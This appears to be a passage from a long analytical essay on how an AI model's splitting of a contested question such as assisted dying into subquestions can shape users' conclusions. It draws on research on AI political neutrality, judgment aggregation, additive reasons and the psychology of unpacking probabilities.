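Facts do sometimes help to end a dispute. The most obvious example is the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sarewitz sees science as only one of several things that made the treaty possible. Diplomats were receptive to cuts before scientists had resolved the main questions, and the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes, which gave industry a reason to agree.

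Measurement also helped in Denver, where the policy makers had said what they wanted from a bullet. This fits Sarewitz's recommendation to bring the conflict of values into the open before asking science to serve whatever goals people agree on. Sarewitz also suggests a "quiet period" in deadlocked controversies, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would have to state their values and interests.

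Sarewitz's cases do not establish that arguing about evidence causes deadlock. Governments tend to commission research on disputes that are already bitter, so the bitterest disputes might be the most researched even if research did not make them worse. His cases also involved agencies, companies and campaigners with a great deal at stake, and a user who is still forming an opinion may be much more willing to change it than they were.

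### What dividing a question must do

Only the argument from selection shows that every division must reframe the question. Any finite list of parts leaves something out and makes what it includes stand out more than it did in the original question. The argument about duties and rights applies only to purely factual divisions, which cannot treat duties and rights as considerations in their own right. Adding an evaluative subquestion can bring them back. Some value judgments will probably enter any set of facts, but they may be too small to affect a conclusion. Displacement is only a risk, and an assistant can reduce it by asking what the user cares about before reporting evidence.

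Even if dividing a question always reframes it, the reframing may not change anyone's conclusion. Readers may notice the emphasis and correct for it, or they may have made up their minds long ago. An undivided answer also has to select what to mention, so this selection is a reason not to divide a question only if dividing it shifts the emphasis further or makes the shift harder to notice.

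## The case that every way of answering frames the question

People who object to a divided answer on assisted dying usually prefer an alternative such as a list of arguments for and against, or no answer at all. Supporters of the third position reply that these alternatives have their own emphases. A two-sided list makes it look as if there are only two positions, and leaves little room for someone who would allow assisted dying for terminal cancer but not for depression. An undivided answer might mention suffering among the reasons to allow assisted dying, then leave it out of the conclusion, without any argument for doing so, by saying that everything depends on how one weighs choice against the protection of life. Refusing to answer leaves users with whatever emphasis they already had.

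If every way of answering frames the question, comparing a divided answer with an undivided one can show that they lead people to different conclusions, but not which one distorted their judgment. The useful questions are then which departures from neutrality are acceptable and how to measure them.

### Why there may be no neutral answer

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can fully achieve it, because moderate views are political positions too and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. They also argue that taking no position favours the stronger side, as when other countries stay out of a war between unequal nations. They add that nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the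 consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern.

They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. Assistants learn from texts and ratings produced by people with political views. Their answers also vary at random, so an assistant that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer.

The argument about moderates counts against an assistant that recommends a compromise, but an assistant can list arguments without recommending anything. The argument about inaction applies better to wars than to conversations, since a user who gets a refusal can ask someone else. Nobody can predict how one reader will react, but researchers can randomly assign different answers to thousands of readers and compare their average conclusions, though it would be hard to decide which average was fair.

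*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the problem, and a partial defence of refusal. Its example is whether a company should prioritise profit or the well-being of its employees. Someone could score each option *a* with

V(a) = β₁ × financial return + β₂ × employee welfare + β₃ × long-term sustainability.

The question doesn't specify how large the three weights, β₁ to β₃, should be, so anyone who gives a single answer has to choose them. This is true even of recommending balance, which may come out ahead only because sustainability has a large weight. An assistant can avoid choosing weights by refusing to answer or by asking which criterion the user cares about, but it is then less helpful.

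A divided answer with no verdict also lets the user set the weights. But its writer has already chosen the three terms in the formula, which leave out, for example, what the company promised its employees when it hired them. Asking the user for a criterion first avoids choosing the terms as well as the weights.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree. Four apply to a single answer, three to an assistant's behaviour as a whole and one to all the assistants in use. The table applies them to dividing a question about assisted dying into parts.

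| Approximation | What it would mean for a divided answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant neither divides the question nor answers it. | The user learns nothing. |
| Avoidance | The assistant gives related facts, such as where assisted dying is legal, without addressing whether it should be. | The user may be frustrated, or take the facts as an endorsement. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The subquestions cover every reasonable viewpoint, including the view that doctors must never kill. | The answer gets long, and someone must decide which viewpoints are reasonable. |
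| Output transparency | The assistant says that its subquestions are all about practice and may favour one side. | The warning may not cancel the influence. |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same subquestions. | The assistant cannot adapt them to what a user cares about. |
| Reflective neutrality | The assistant picks subquestions that match the user's own values. | The user may never encounter an opposing consideration. |
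| System transparency | The developer publishes which kinds of subquestion the assistant tends to choose. | Users who know about a bias may still be influenced by it. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants divide the question differently. | Users must consult several assistants, which may contradict each other. |

The purely factual four-part answer is closer to avoidance than to reasonable pluralism. It may look pluralistic because it takes opponents' worries about safeguards seriously, but it reports facts related to the question without addressing it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. An assistant could avoid the question by replying that schools currently get 30%, but the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%. Similarly, a user who asks whether assisted dying should be legal may take the statement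 that 98% of cases follow the rules as a recommendation to legalise it.

Pluralism also has a practical risk, because an assistant that had to cover every reasonable viewpoint could end up refusing more often. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversy instead.

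Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. An assistant that asks what users care about before choosing subquestions moves towards reflective neutrality, but risks telling them only what fits their existing views. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* suggests a compromise. Its author, Andrew Hall, a political scientist who consults for Meta, thinks users should choose a perspective openly instead of having an assistant infer one from their history. He built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of ideological ones. A similar menu for assisted dying could offer one set of subquestions about practice and another about principle, so that even users who read only one would know the other existed.

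### Maximum equal approval

To choose among approximations, a developer needs a way to measure how well each one works. Stray (2025) proposes one in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, published in February 2025 by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Under this measure, which Stray calls "maximum equal approval", an answer to a controversial question should win approval from the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage should be as high as possible. This is a stricter form of neutrality by approval.

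To measure approval, researchers would ask people whether the answer fairly represents their view alongside others, not whether it is the answer they wanted. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as accurate accounts of their views.

Suppose researchers showed three answers about assisted dying to supporters and opponents of legalisation and got these results, which are invented:

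| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Four factual parts | 90% | 50% |
| Refusal | 20% | 20% |
| Seven parts, covering practice and principle | 65% | 65% |

The first step is to discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. This rules out the refusal, which gets less approval from each side than either of the other answers does. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. This is the seven-part answer, which has no gap, while the four-part answer has a gap of 40 percentage points.

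It wins even though the four-part answer has higher average approval, at 70% against 65%. Stray insists on equality on the grounds that people who disagree deserve equal respect, whether or not their opinions are equally good. The winning percentage could also be low, because people with strong views often see even careful coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Stray imagines that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

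### Testing the idea on 20 issues

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the United States. They chose 20 issues on which values divide the public, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they collected ten prompts, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it.

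The researchers collected 1,600 responses, eight for each prompt. Five of the eight were the default responses of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one against it and one balanced. The balanced response had a short opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. The researchers limited it to 150 words, kept the two sides' paragraphs the same length and varied which side came first.

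Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and read one response on each, for 29,736 readings in total. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and 0.75 means agreeing.

Every issue had at least one response whose average score was above 0.60 with each side. An average of 0.60 indicates only mild approval, not that 60% of people approved. On school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, the best responses reached 0.70 with each side.

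Across all issues, the balanced responses averaged 0.68 on the more conservative side and 0.69 on the more liberal side. They came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, while no other type of response did so on more than 15%. GPT's default responses scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals.

A developer might worry that people would abandon a balanced assistant for one that agreed with them. Approval of one-sided responses that took the reader's side averaged 0.74 among conservatives and 0.75 among liberals. Approval of balanced responses was about 0.06 lower in each group, or roughly 8%. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives (26%) and moving police funding to social services for liberals (14%). Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who objected to including the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced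 answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

The balanced responses presented one side and then the other, and none of these responses was designed as a divided answer, so the study supports a fair undivided answer more directly than any kind of division. Readers criticised about 6% of the responses they strongly disliked for applying cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions, which they found dehumanising. This suggests how readers might react to a purely factual division.

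### What approval can miss

Readers may approve of an answer even if it changes their minds in a way they don't notice, as the reassuring four-part answer could. Approval and influence can occur together. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment in which voters rated an AI guide as unbiased and also reported a stronger intention to vote than people who used their usual sources.

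In *Politically Neutral AI*, a June 2025 research proposal, Stray planned to measure people's political opinions before and after they read an answer. The 2026 study measured approval but not changes of opinion, so it cannot show whether the most approved answers were also neutral in their effect on readers' opinions.

Ratings of fairness may also partly reflect whether readers agree with the response. People considered an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that covered both sides. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was on average no more than 2% lower for balanced responses than for those that took the reader's side.

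Approval also cannot show whether an answer omits a consideration that neither side has thought of. Suppose legalising assisted dying affects how relatives grieve, but neither supporters nor opponents mention this. An answer that leaves it out would lose no approval. Participants in the study read only one response on each issue, so they could not spot omissions by comparing answers.

People outside the main camps may be left out too. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides of an issue by grouping people with similar opinions. Under the method they cite, dividing a population into five sides guarantees representation only to like-minded groups that make up at least a fifth of the population. Disabled people who depend on daily care and share a distinctive worry about assisted dying could easily fall below that threshold. According to Stray's 2025 article, a position might also merit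 inclusion because it matters greatly to many people's lives, but that requires a judgment, which a survey of opinions can't provide.

Defenders of the approach reply that influence is not a fault in itself. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. Stray thinks the side with better arguments should persuade people, provided both sides agree that the presentation was fair. Stray and colleagues also expect each side to act as a check on the other by objecting to weak versions of its own arguments and misleading versions of its opponents'. They hope this will make answers more accurate, but leave that for future research to test.

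This argument is a good reply to the claim that a neutral answer must have no effect. It is less convincing about the choice of subquestions, because people can object to a bad argument in the answer more easily than to a good one left out. For example, both sides might approve of the four-part answer for years without asking why all four parts were about practice.

Experts might notice missing considerations that other readers would not. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had senior experts write standards for judging whether a response is approximately neutral, with different rules for different types of prompt. For questions about what should happen, the rules require a balanced presentation that does not steer the reader. Two other experts then applied the standards to about 160 responses. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect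 and 0 is chance, above the researchers' minimum of 0.67. So experts can apply such rules fairly consistently, but they could still all overlook the same missing consideration. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could define neutrality differently, and that another equally qualified panel might have reached different verdicts.

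## When answers to the parts settle the whole, and when they do not

Even when the subquestions leave nothing out, the user still has to combine the answers into a conclusion. Some ways of combining them are mistakes of logic or arithmetic.

### When dividing a question makes no difference

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, defines a set of answers as "settling" a claim if it entails either the claim or its negation. For example, knowing whether it is sunny and whether it is warm settles whether it is both. But learning that it is not both sunny and warm leaves open whether it is sunny.

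By this definition, the four factual answers on assisted dying don't settle whether it should be legal until the user adds a value judgment, such as that the law should allow it if fewer than one case in a thousand involves pressure.

If a divided answer and an undivided one give a consistent user the same information, dividing the question cannot change that user's conclusion when four conditions hold. First, the parts, together with the user's values, cover everything relevant. Second, where the conclusion depends on a series of events, the user estimates the probability of each event assuming the earlier ones happened. Third, splitting a consideration into several items does not change its total weight. Fourth, the weight of each consideration does not depend on the answers to the other parts.

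### Majority votes on the parts

Suppose three people agree that assisted dying should be legal if and only if it prevents suffering and preventing that suffering is enough to justify it. They vote as follows.

| | Does it prevent suffering? | Is that enough to justify it? | Should it be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person B | Yes | No | No |
| Person C | No | Yes | No |
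| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group accepts each premise by two votes to one but rejects the conclusion by two to one, even though each member's views are consistent. A and B accept one premise, A and C accept the other, and only A accepts both.

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so the group accepts every premise by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

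List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. A group cannot always follow its members' majority view on every question and also keep its views consistent.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns individuals' yes-or-no judgments into group judgments on at least two claims and on whether both are true. If such a procedure works for any set of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal influence and applies the same rule to every claim, it cannot also guarantee that the group takes a position on every claim, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its views.

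One way for a group to avoid this problem is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows, which means giving up equal treatment of the premises and the conclusion. But people may disagree about what counts as a premise, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" that would settle it. Someone who is certain that assisted dying should be illegal, and who accepts that it prevents suffering, can infer that preventing suffering is not enough to justify it. That person treats their view on legality as a premise and their view on one of the supposed premises as the conclusion.

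Another way to avoid contradictions is to accept only claims with very broad support. For *k* claims, a majority larger than (*k* − 1)/*k* is enough. With the three claims in the table, the group would need more than two thirds, so neither premise would pass. With seven yes-or-no parts and a conclusion, it would need more than seven eighths, and might decide very little.

Whoever picks the parts can exploit the dilemma. Dietrich imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although two of its three members think they won't. The chair drops that question and instead asks the board to vote on whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. The board answers yes to both by two to one, with different majorities, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise. The chair reverses the result even though Dietrich assumes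 that no member's opinions change.

### What carries over to a single user

List and Pettit's theorem is about combining several people's opinions, so it does not show that an answer divided into parts will mislead a single user whose opinions are consistent. The dilemma can still arise if the assistant reports what most other people think. An assistant could truthfully write that most doctors in a survey think assisted dying prevents suffering, and that most think preventing suffering would be enough to justify it. A user might conclude that most of these doctors support legalisation when, as in the table, most oppose it.

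A similar problem arises when one person turns probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose a user knows that a country enforces exactly two of its three safeguards, but has no idea which two. Each safeguard has a two-thirds chance of being enforced, but there is no chance that all three are. If the user accepts any claim that is more likely than not, they will accept separately that each safeguard is enforced, and those three beliefs together imply that all of them are.

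Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, use an example with the same structure and compare it to the voting problem, with three possible states of the world in place of three voters. Requiring a higher probability for belief doesn't remove the difficulty. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a person can be 99.9999% sure that any given ticket will lose, but if they believe this of every ticket, their beliefs imply that nobody will win.

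Dietrich and List prove that, except in limiting cases, no rule that decides whether a person believes each claim from that claim's probability alone can both preserve what the person was already certain of and always produce a complete and consistent set of beliefs. If people may suspend judgment but must still accept everything that follows from their beliefs, the only rule left is to believe only what is certain. In a further paper, Dietrich and List conclude that any worthwhile relation between probabilities and beliefs must be "holistic", meaning that whether to believe one claim depends on other claims too.

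MacCoun's formula gave an assistant a reason to report probabilities instead of announcing that the safeguards work. This example shows that separate probabilities may not be enough. If a user knows only that each of three safeguards has a two-thirds chance of being enforced, the chance that all three are enforced could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. The assistant also has to say how the safeguards are related.

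### Splitting one consideration into several

Suppose a user sees one consideration for legalisation, respect for a patient's choice, and scores it +1. The user also sees one against, the risk of abuse, and scores it −1. The average is 0, so the two considerations balance.

An assistant then splits the risk of abuse into impatient heirs, hard-pressed hospitals and mistaken prognoses. If the user scores each of these −1 and gives all four items equal weight, the average becomes

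(1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5.

The user now leans against legalisation without having learned anything new. Splitting the patient's choice into three items instead would have given an average of +0.5. With one item in favour and *k* against, the average is (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*), so listing nine kinds of abuse would lower it to −0.8.

To avoid this, the user can divide the original weight among the new items. Respect for choice keeps its weight of one half, and each kind of abuse gets one sixth. The total is then 1/2 − 3/6, which is 0 again.

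Splitting a question into parts should sometimes change how much weight a user gives a concern. A user who had never thought about hospitals under financial pressure may see them on the list and decide that abuse is a bigger worry than they had supposed. But that is a judgment about hospitals, and the length of the list is no evidence for it, because three items might describe three separate dangers or the same danger in three ways.

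The four-part answer on assisted dying has an overlap of this kind. One part is about whether the safeguards work and another is about whether anyone pressures vulnerable people, although safeguards are partly meant to prevent pressure. A user who weighs the four parts equally gives these two half the total weight. Which side this distortion helps depends on the findings as well as on the list of parts. If the evidence on both parts is reassuring, for example, the extra weight favours legalisation.

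### Long chains

Opponents of assisted dying sometimes argue that a narrow law would lead, step by step, to a much broader one. Suppose an assistant divides that argument into six steps and gives each a probability of 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If each step had a probability of 0.9, the result would be about 0.53. The whole sequence can therefore be unlikely even when each step is likely, and a modest change in every estimate can double the result.

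The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For two steps, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Steps towards a broader law probably depend on one another, because a legislature that has loosened the rules once may be more willing to do it again. If the first of six steps has a probability of 0.8, and each later one has a probability of 0.95 once the previous steps have occurred, the probability of all six is about 0.62. Someone who ignored the dependence and used 0.8 for every step would get about 0.26.

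The law could also be broadened in other ways, such as by a single court ruling without any of the six steps. If such a ruling had a probability of 0.3, independent of the six steps, the chance of a broader law would rise from 0.26 to about 0.48.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver on these grounds. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which implied at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 75%.

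Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The mistake was keeping the later estimates at 50%, since a candidate who had passed four stages was probably stronger than Silver had thought. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention. Yudkowsky also warns that anyone who wants an outcome to look unlikely will be tempted to list more stages.

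Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning goes too far. He criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for multiplying a long series of estimates to judge whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the figure had been high enough. He thinks going through the steps makes people consider what has to happen. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

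Which chain of probabilities an assistant chooses to multiply can matter as much as the estimates in it. Suppose a law on assisted dying has six safeguards, each of which works 90% of the time and independently of the others. An assistant could report that all six work in only about 53% of cases, or that all six fail in only one case in a million. The first figure makes the law look careless, while the second makes it look extremely safe. If one working safeguard is enough to stop a wrongful death, the second figure is the relevant one, but it depends heavily on the safeguards being independent. A patient whose family has coached him to hide their pressure may deceive every doctor he meets, so the chance that all six fail could be far higher than one in a million.

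### Considerations that change each other's weight

Adding up considerations assumes that each has a fixed weight. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, sets out the assumption formally. Each factor *x* is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a weight *w*, which is positive if the factor counts in favour of an act. The act is permissible if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

is greater than zero. No factor's weight depends on which other factors are present.

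The philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked this assumption in *The additive fallacy* (1988). The assumption underlies what Kagan called "contrast arguments", which compare two cases that differ in one factor to find out whether that factor matters. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes such arguments as pervasive in moral philosophy.

In a famous contrast argument about euthanasia from 1975, the philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If that is right, giving a patient a lethal drug is in itself no worse than withholding treatment. But the conclusion applies to patients only if the difference between killing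 and letting die matters equally in both cases. It might matter a good deal when doctors are treating patients who want to die, even if it doesn't matter when two men want a boy dead for money.

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another case, or even count against. This view is called the holism of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives several examples. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

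Assisted dying is another plausible example. A patient's request may count for more where good palliative care is available, because the patient has turned down a real alternative. Without such care, a request may show only that the patient wants the pain to stop. An answer that covers patients' choices and palliative care in separate paragraphs could be accurate on both and still miss this connection.

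Fixed weights cannot represent some combinations of reasons. Keeling takes an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but are less of a nuisance together because the rain cools the runner. Suppose someone should run when it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not when it is only hot or only raining. Heat alone rules out a run only if w₁ − w₂ is below zero, and rain alone does so only if w₂ − w₁ is below zero. Adding the two conditions gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

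Defenders of the additive model reply that the real reason against running is discomfort, and that heat and rain matter only because they affect how uncomfortable the runner will be. On this view, fixed weights belong to ultimate reasons, which don't derive their importance from anything else. Crisp makes this reply to Dancy in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), and suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Wolfgang Schwarz likewise defends adding up value by starting from the things people value for their own sake.

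This defends the additive model well but gives little support to the four-part answer. Safeguards and spending on palliative care matter because of what they do for patients, so they are not ultimate reasons, and the defence doesn't show that their weights are fixed. To rely on it, an assistant would have to divide the question into things like suffering, choice and the wrongness of killing, then explain how the facts bear on each.

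Even then, Keeling argues, the user needs more than a set of weights. Two users might give equal weight to a patient's request and to suffering that nobody can relieve, yet one would allow assisted dying only if both are present, while the other would allow it if either is. When only one is present, the sum is zero for both users, and they disagree about whether zero is enough. Setting a different cut-off for each case would fix the arithmetic, but Keeling contends that no plausible modification makes the model work as a general account of reasons.

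A practical remedy is for the assistant to ask about combinations directly, for example whether a patient's request should count for less where palliative care is poor. But seven considerations form 21 pairs, so the assistant would still have to choose which pairs to raise.

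## How dividing a question changes people's judgments

A perfectly consistent person would judge a risk or a consideration the same way however finely it was divided. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested whether real people do this, mostly with car repairs, diagnoses and job offers. Almost none of their experiments are about moral or political questions, so applying the results to assisted dying takes some inference.

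### Missing branches

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a machine might fail. A fault tree divides a failure into categories of cause, often with a last branch for everything else. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) gave people trees for a car that fails to start. Each tree had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems".

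People barely noticed when branches were missing from the tree. Those who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starter, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. Experienced garage mechanics also overlooked omissions.

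This supports the critics' argument about selection, because it happened despite a branch reminding people that other causes existed, and the four-part answer on assisted dying has no such reminder. But few people have strong feelings about ignition systems, so the result applies better to users who have not thought much about assisted dying than to those with a firm principle.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made the kind of failure it covered seem more important. Adding detail to the branches without splitting them had only small effects.

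### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained the unpacking effect by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory adds a rule called subadditivity. Suppose A is a general description, such as "homicide", and A₁ and A₂ are the two kinds of homicide, by an acquaintance and by a stranger. Then

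s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

A description that names the specific kinds of thing a general word covers gets at least as much support as the general word alone. When people judge each kind separately, their judgments add up to at least as much support as the description that names the kinds together.

Suppose "the law will be abused" has a support of 1 and "it will not be abused" has a support of 4. The judged probability of abuse is then 1/5, or 20%. If listing impatient heirs, hard-pressed hospitals and mistaken prognoses raises the support for abuse to 2, the probability becomes 2/6, or about 33%. Listing the ways safeguards prevent abuse would lower it again.

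*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who were told about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% for the short list.

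Reminding doctors of diseases they had forgotten can explain at most part of the long list's effect. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than that. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Physicians don't need reminding that a patient might live for six years, so naming an outcome seems to make people judge it more likely by drawing their attention to it.

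When there are only two possibilities, the problem mostly goes away. Among 149 medical students, those asked for a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay said 78% on average, and those asked for the same patient's chance of dying during it said 21%, for a total of 99%.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation of why the excess grows with the number of parts. It assumes that people imagine a small number of cases, N, and see how often the event happens, then pull the result towards 50% by an amount that depends on a number α. Their average estimate of a true probability P is

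(N × P + α) / (N + 2α).

With N = 8 and α = 1, someone would judge a 10% risk to be 18%. If they split an event into M parts and judge each one separately, the estimates will add up to more than their estimate of the whole by

(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α),

which is 10 percentage points for every extra part. Judging three kinds of abuse separately would therefore add 20 points. For two outcomes that cover every possibility, the pulls towards 50% cancel out, which fits the medical students' answers.

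The kind of evidence also matters. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people about one course a student had taken and asked how likely each of four main subjects was: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The student was certainly studying one of the four, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but 108 people gave probabilities that added up to more. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four subjects, as statistics does, than when it fitted none of them well, as modern physics does. Similarly, a moving description of frail, isolated patients could make every kind of abuse on a list seem more likely.

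### When listing examples lowers a probability

Unpacking can also lower the judged probability of an event. In later experiments, reported in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing untypical examples had this effect, while listing typical ones made no difference. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

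Sloman and colleagues suggest that people judge a category by the examples they have in mind. People asked about "a disease" think of cancer and heart disease, but when given a list of rarer causes, they think of those instead. An assistant that illustrated abuse of an assisted-dying law with forged signatures and mixed-up files might therefore make abuse seem less likely than if it had given no examples, because readers would picture a forger instead of a tired family pressuring a patient.

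The variety of the examples also affects people's judgments. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the listed examples were diverse than when they were similar. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month, and a more diverse version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki.

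Detail can also make an event harder to take in. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when its details already came easily to mind. Redden and Frederick think people treat a complicated description as a sign that the event is improbable. Whether a list raises or lowers a reader's estimate therefore depends on how familiar, typical and varied its items are, not on its length alone.

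### Equal shares

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to start by giving each one the same probability. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people's estimates stay too close to these equal shares, so the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. This is a problem for decision analysts, who usually choose the division themselves before asking an expert for probabilities.

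The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich produced a similar effect in 2003 by changing only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, whereas asking whether the hottest day of next week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans after publishing their plan. The table gives the average probabilities for three of the questions.

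| Question | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% (seven possibilities) |
| A weather event covering five of the seven days | 57% | 67% (seven possibilities) |
| A job applicant gets the offer | 60% | 48% (ten possibilities) |

The effects were mostly smaller than in the original studies, and a question about business showed no clear effect. People judging the job applicant showed the effect even though they had first read part of a recommendation letter, so having some relevant information did not prevent it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that letting people answer with a range instead of a single figure does not prevent it either.

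But the wording's effect on what people chose to do did not replicate. In the original research, 23% of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested more. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference small enough to be chance. This is one reason to be cautious about assuming that a shift in someone's probability estimate will also shift their conclusion about a law.

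### Splitting and the weight of values

People also seem to lean towards equal shares when they decide how much different things matter. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes the same tendency when people divide money among investments or choices among products.

The decision researchers Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt ran the classic experiment on splitting bias in 1988. They asked people to assign weights to three objectives, and varied the total number of items these were divided into from three to six. People gave an objective more total weight when it was divided into more items, and this happened with several ways of asking for the weights.

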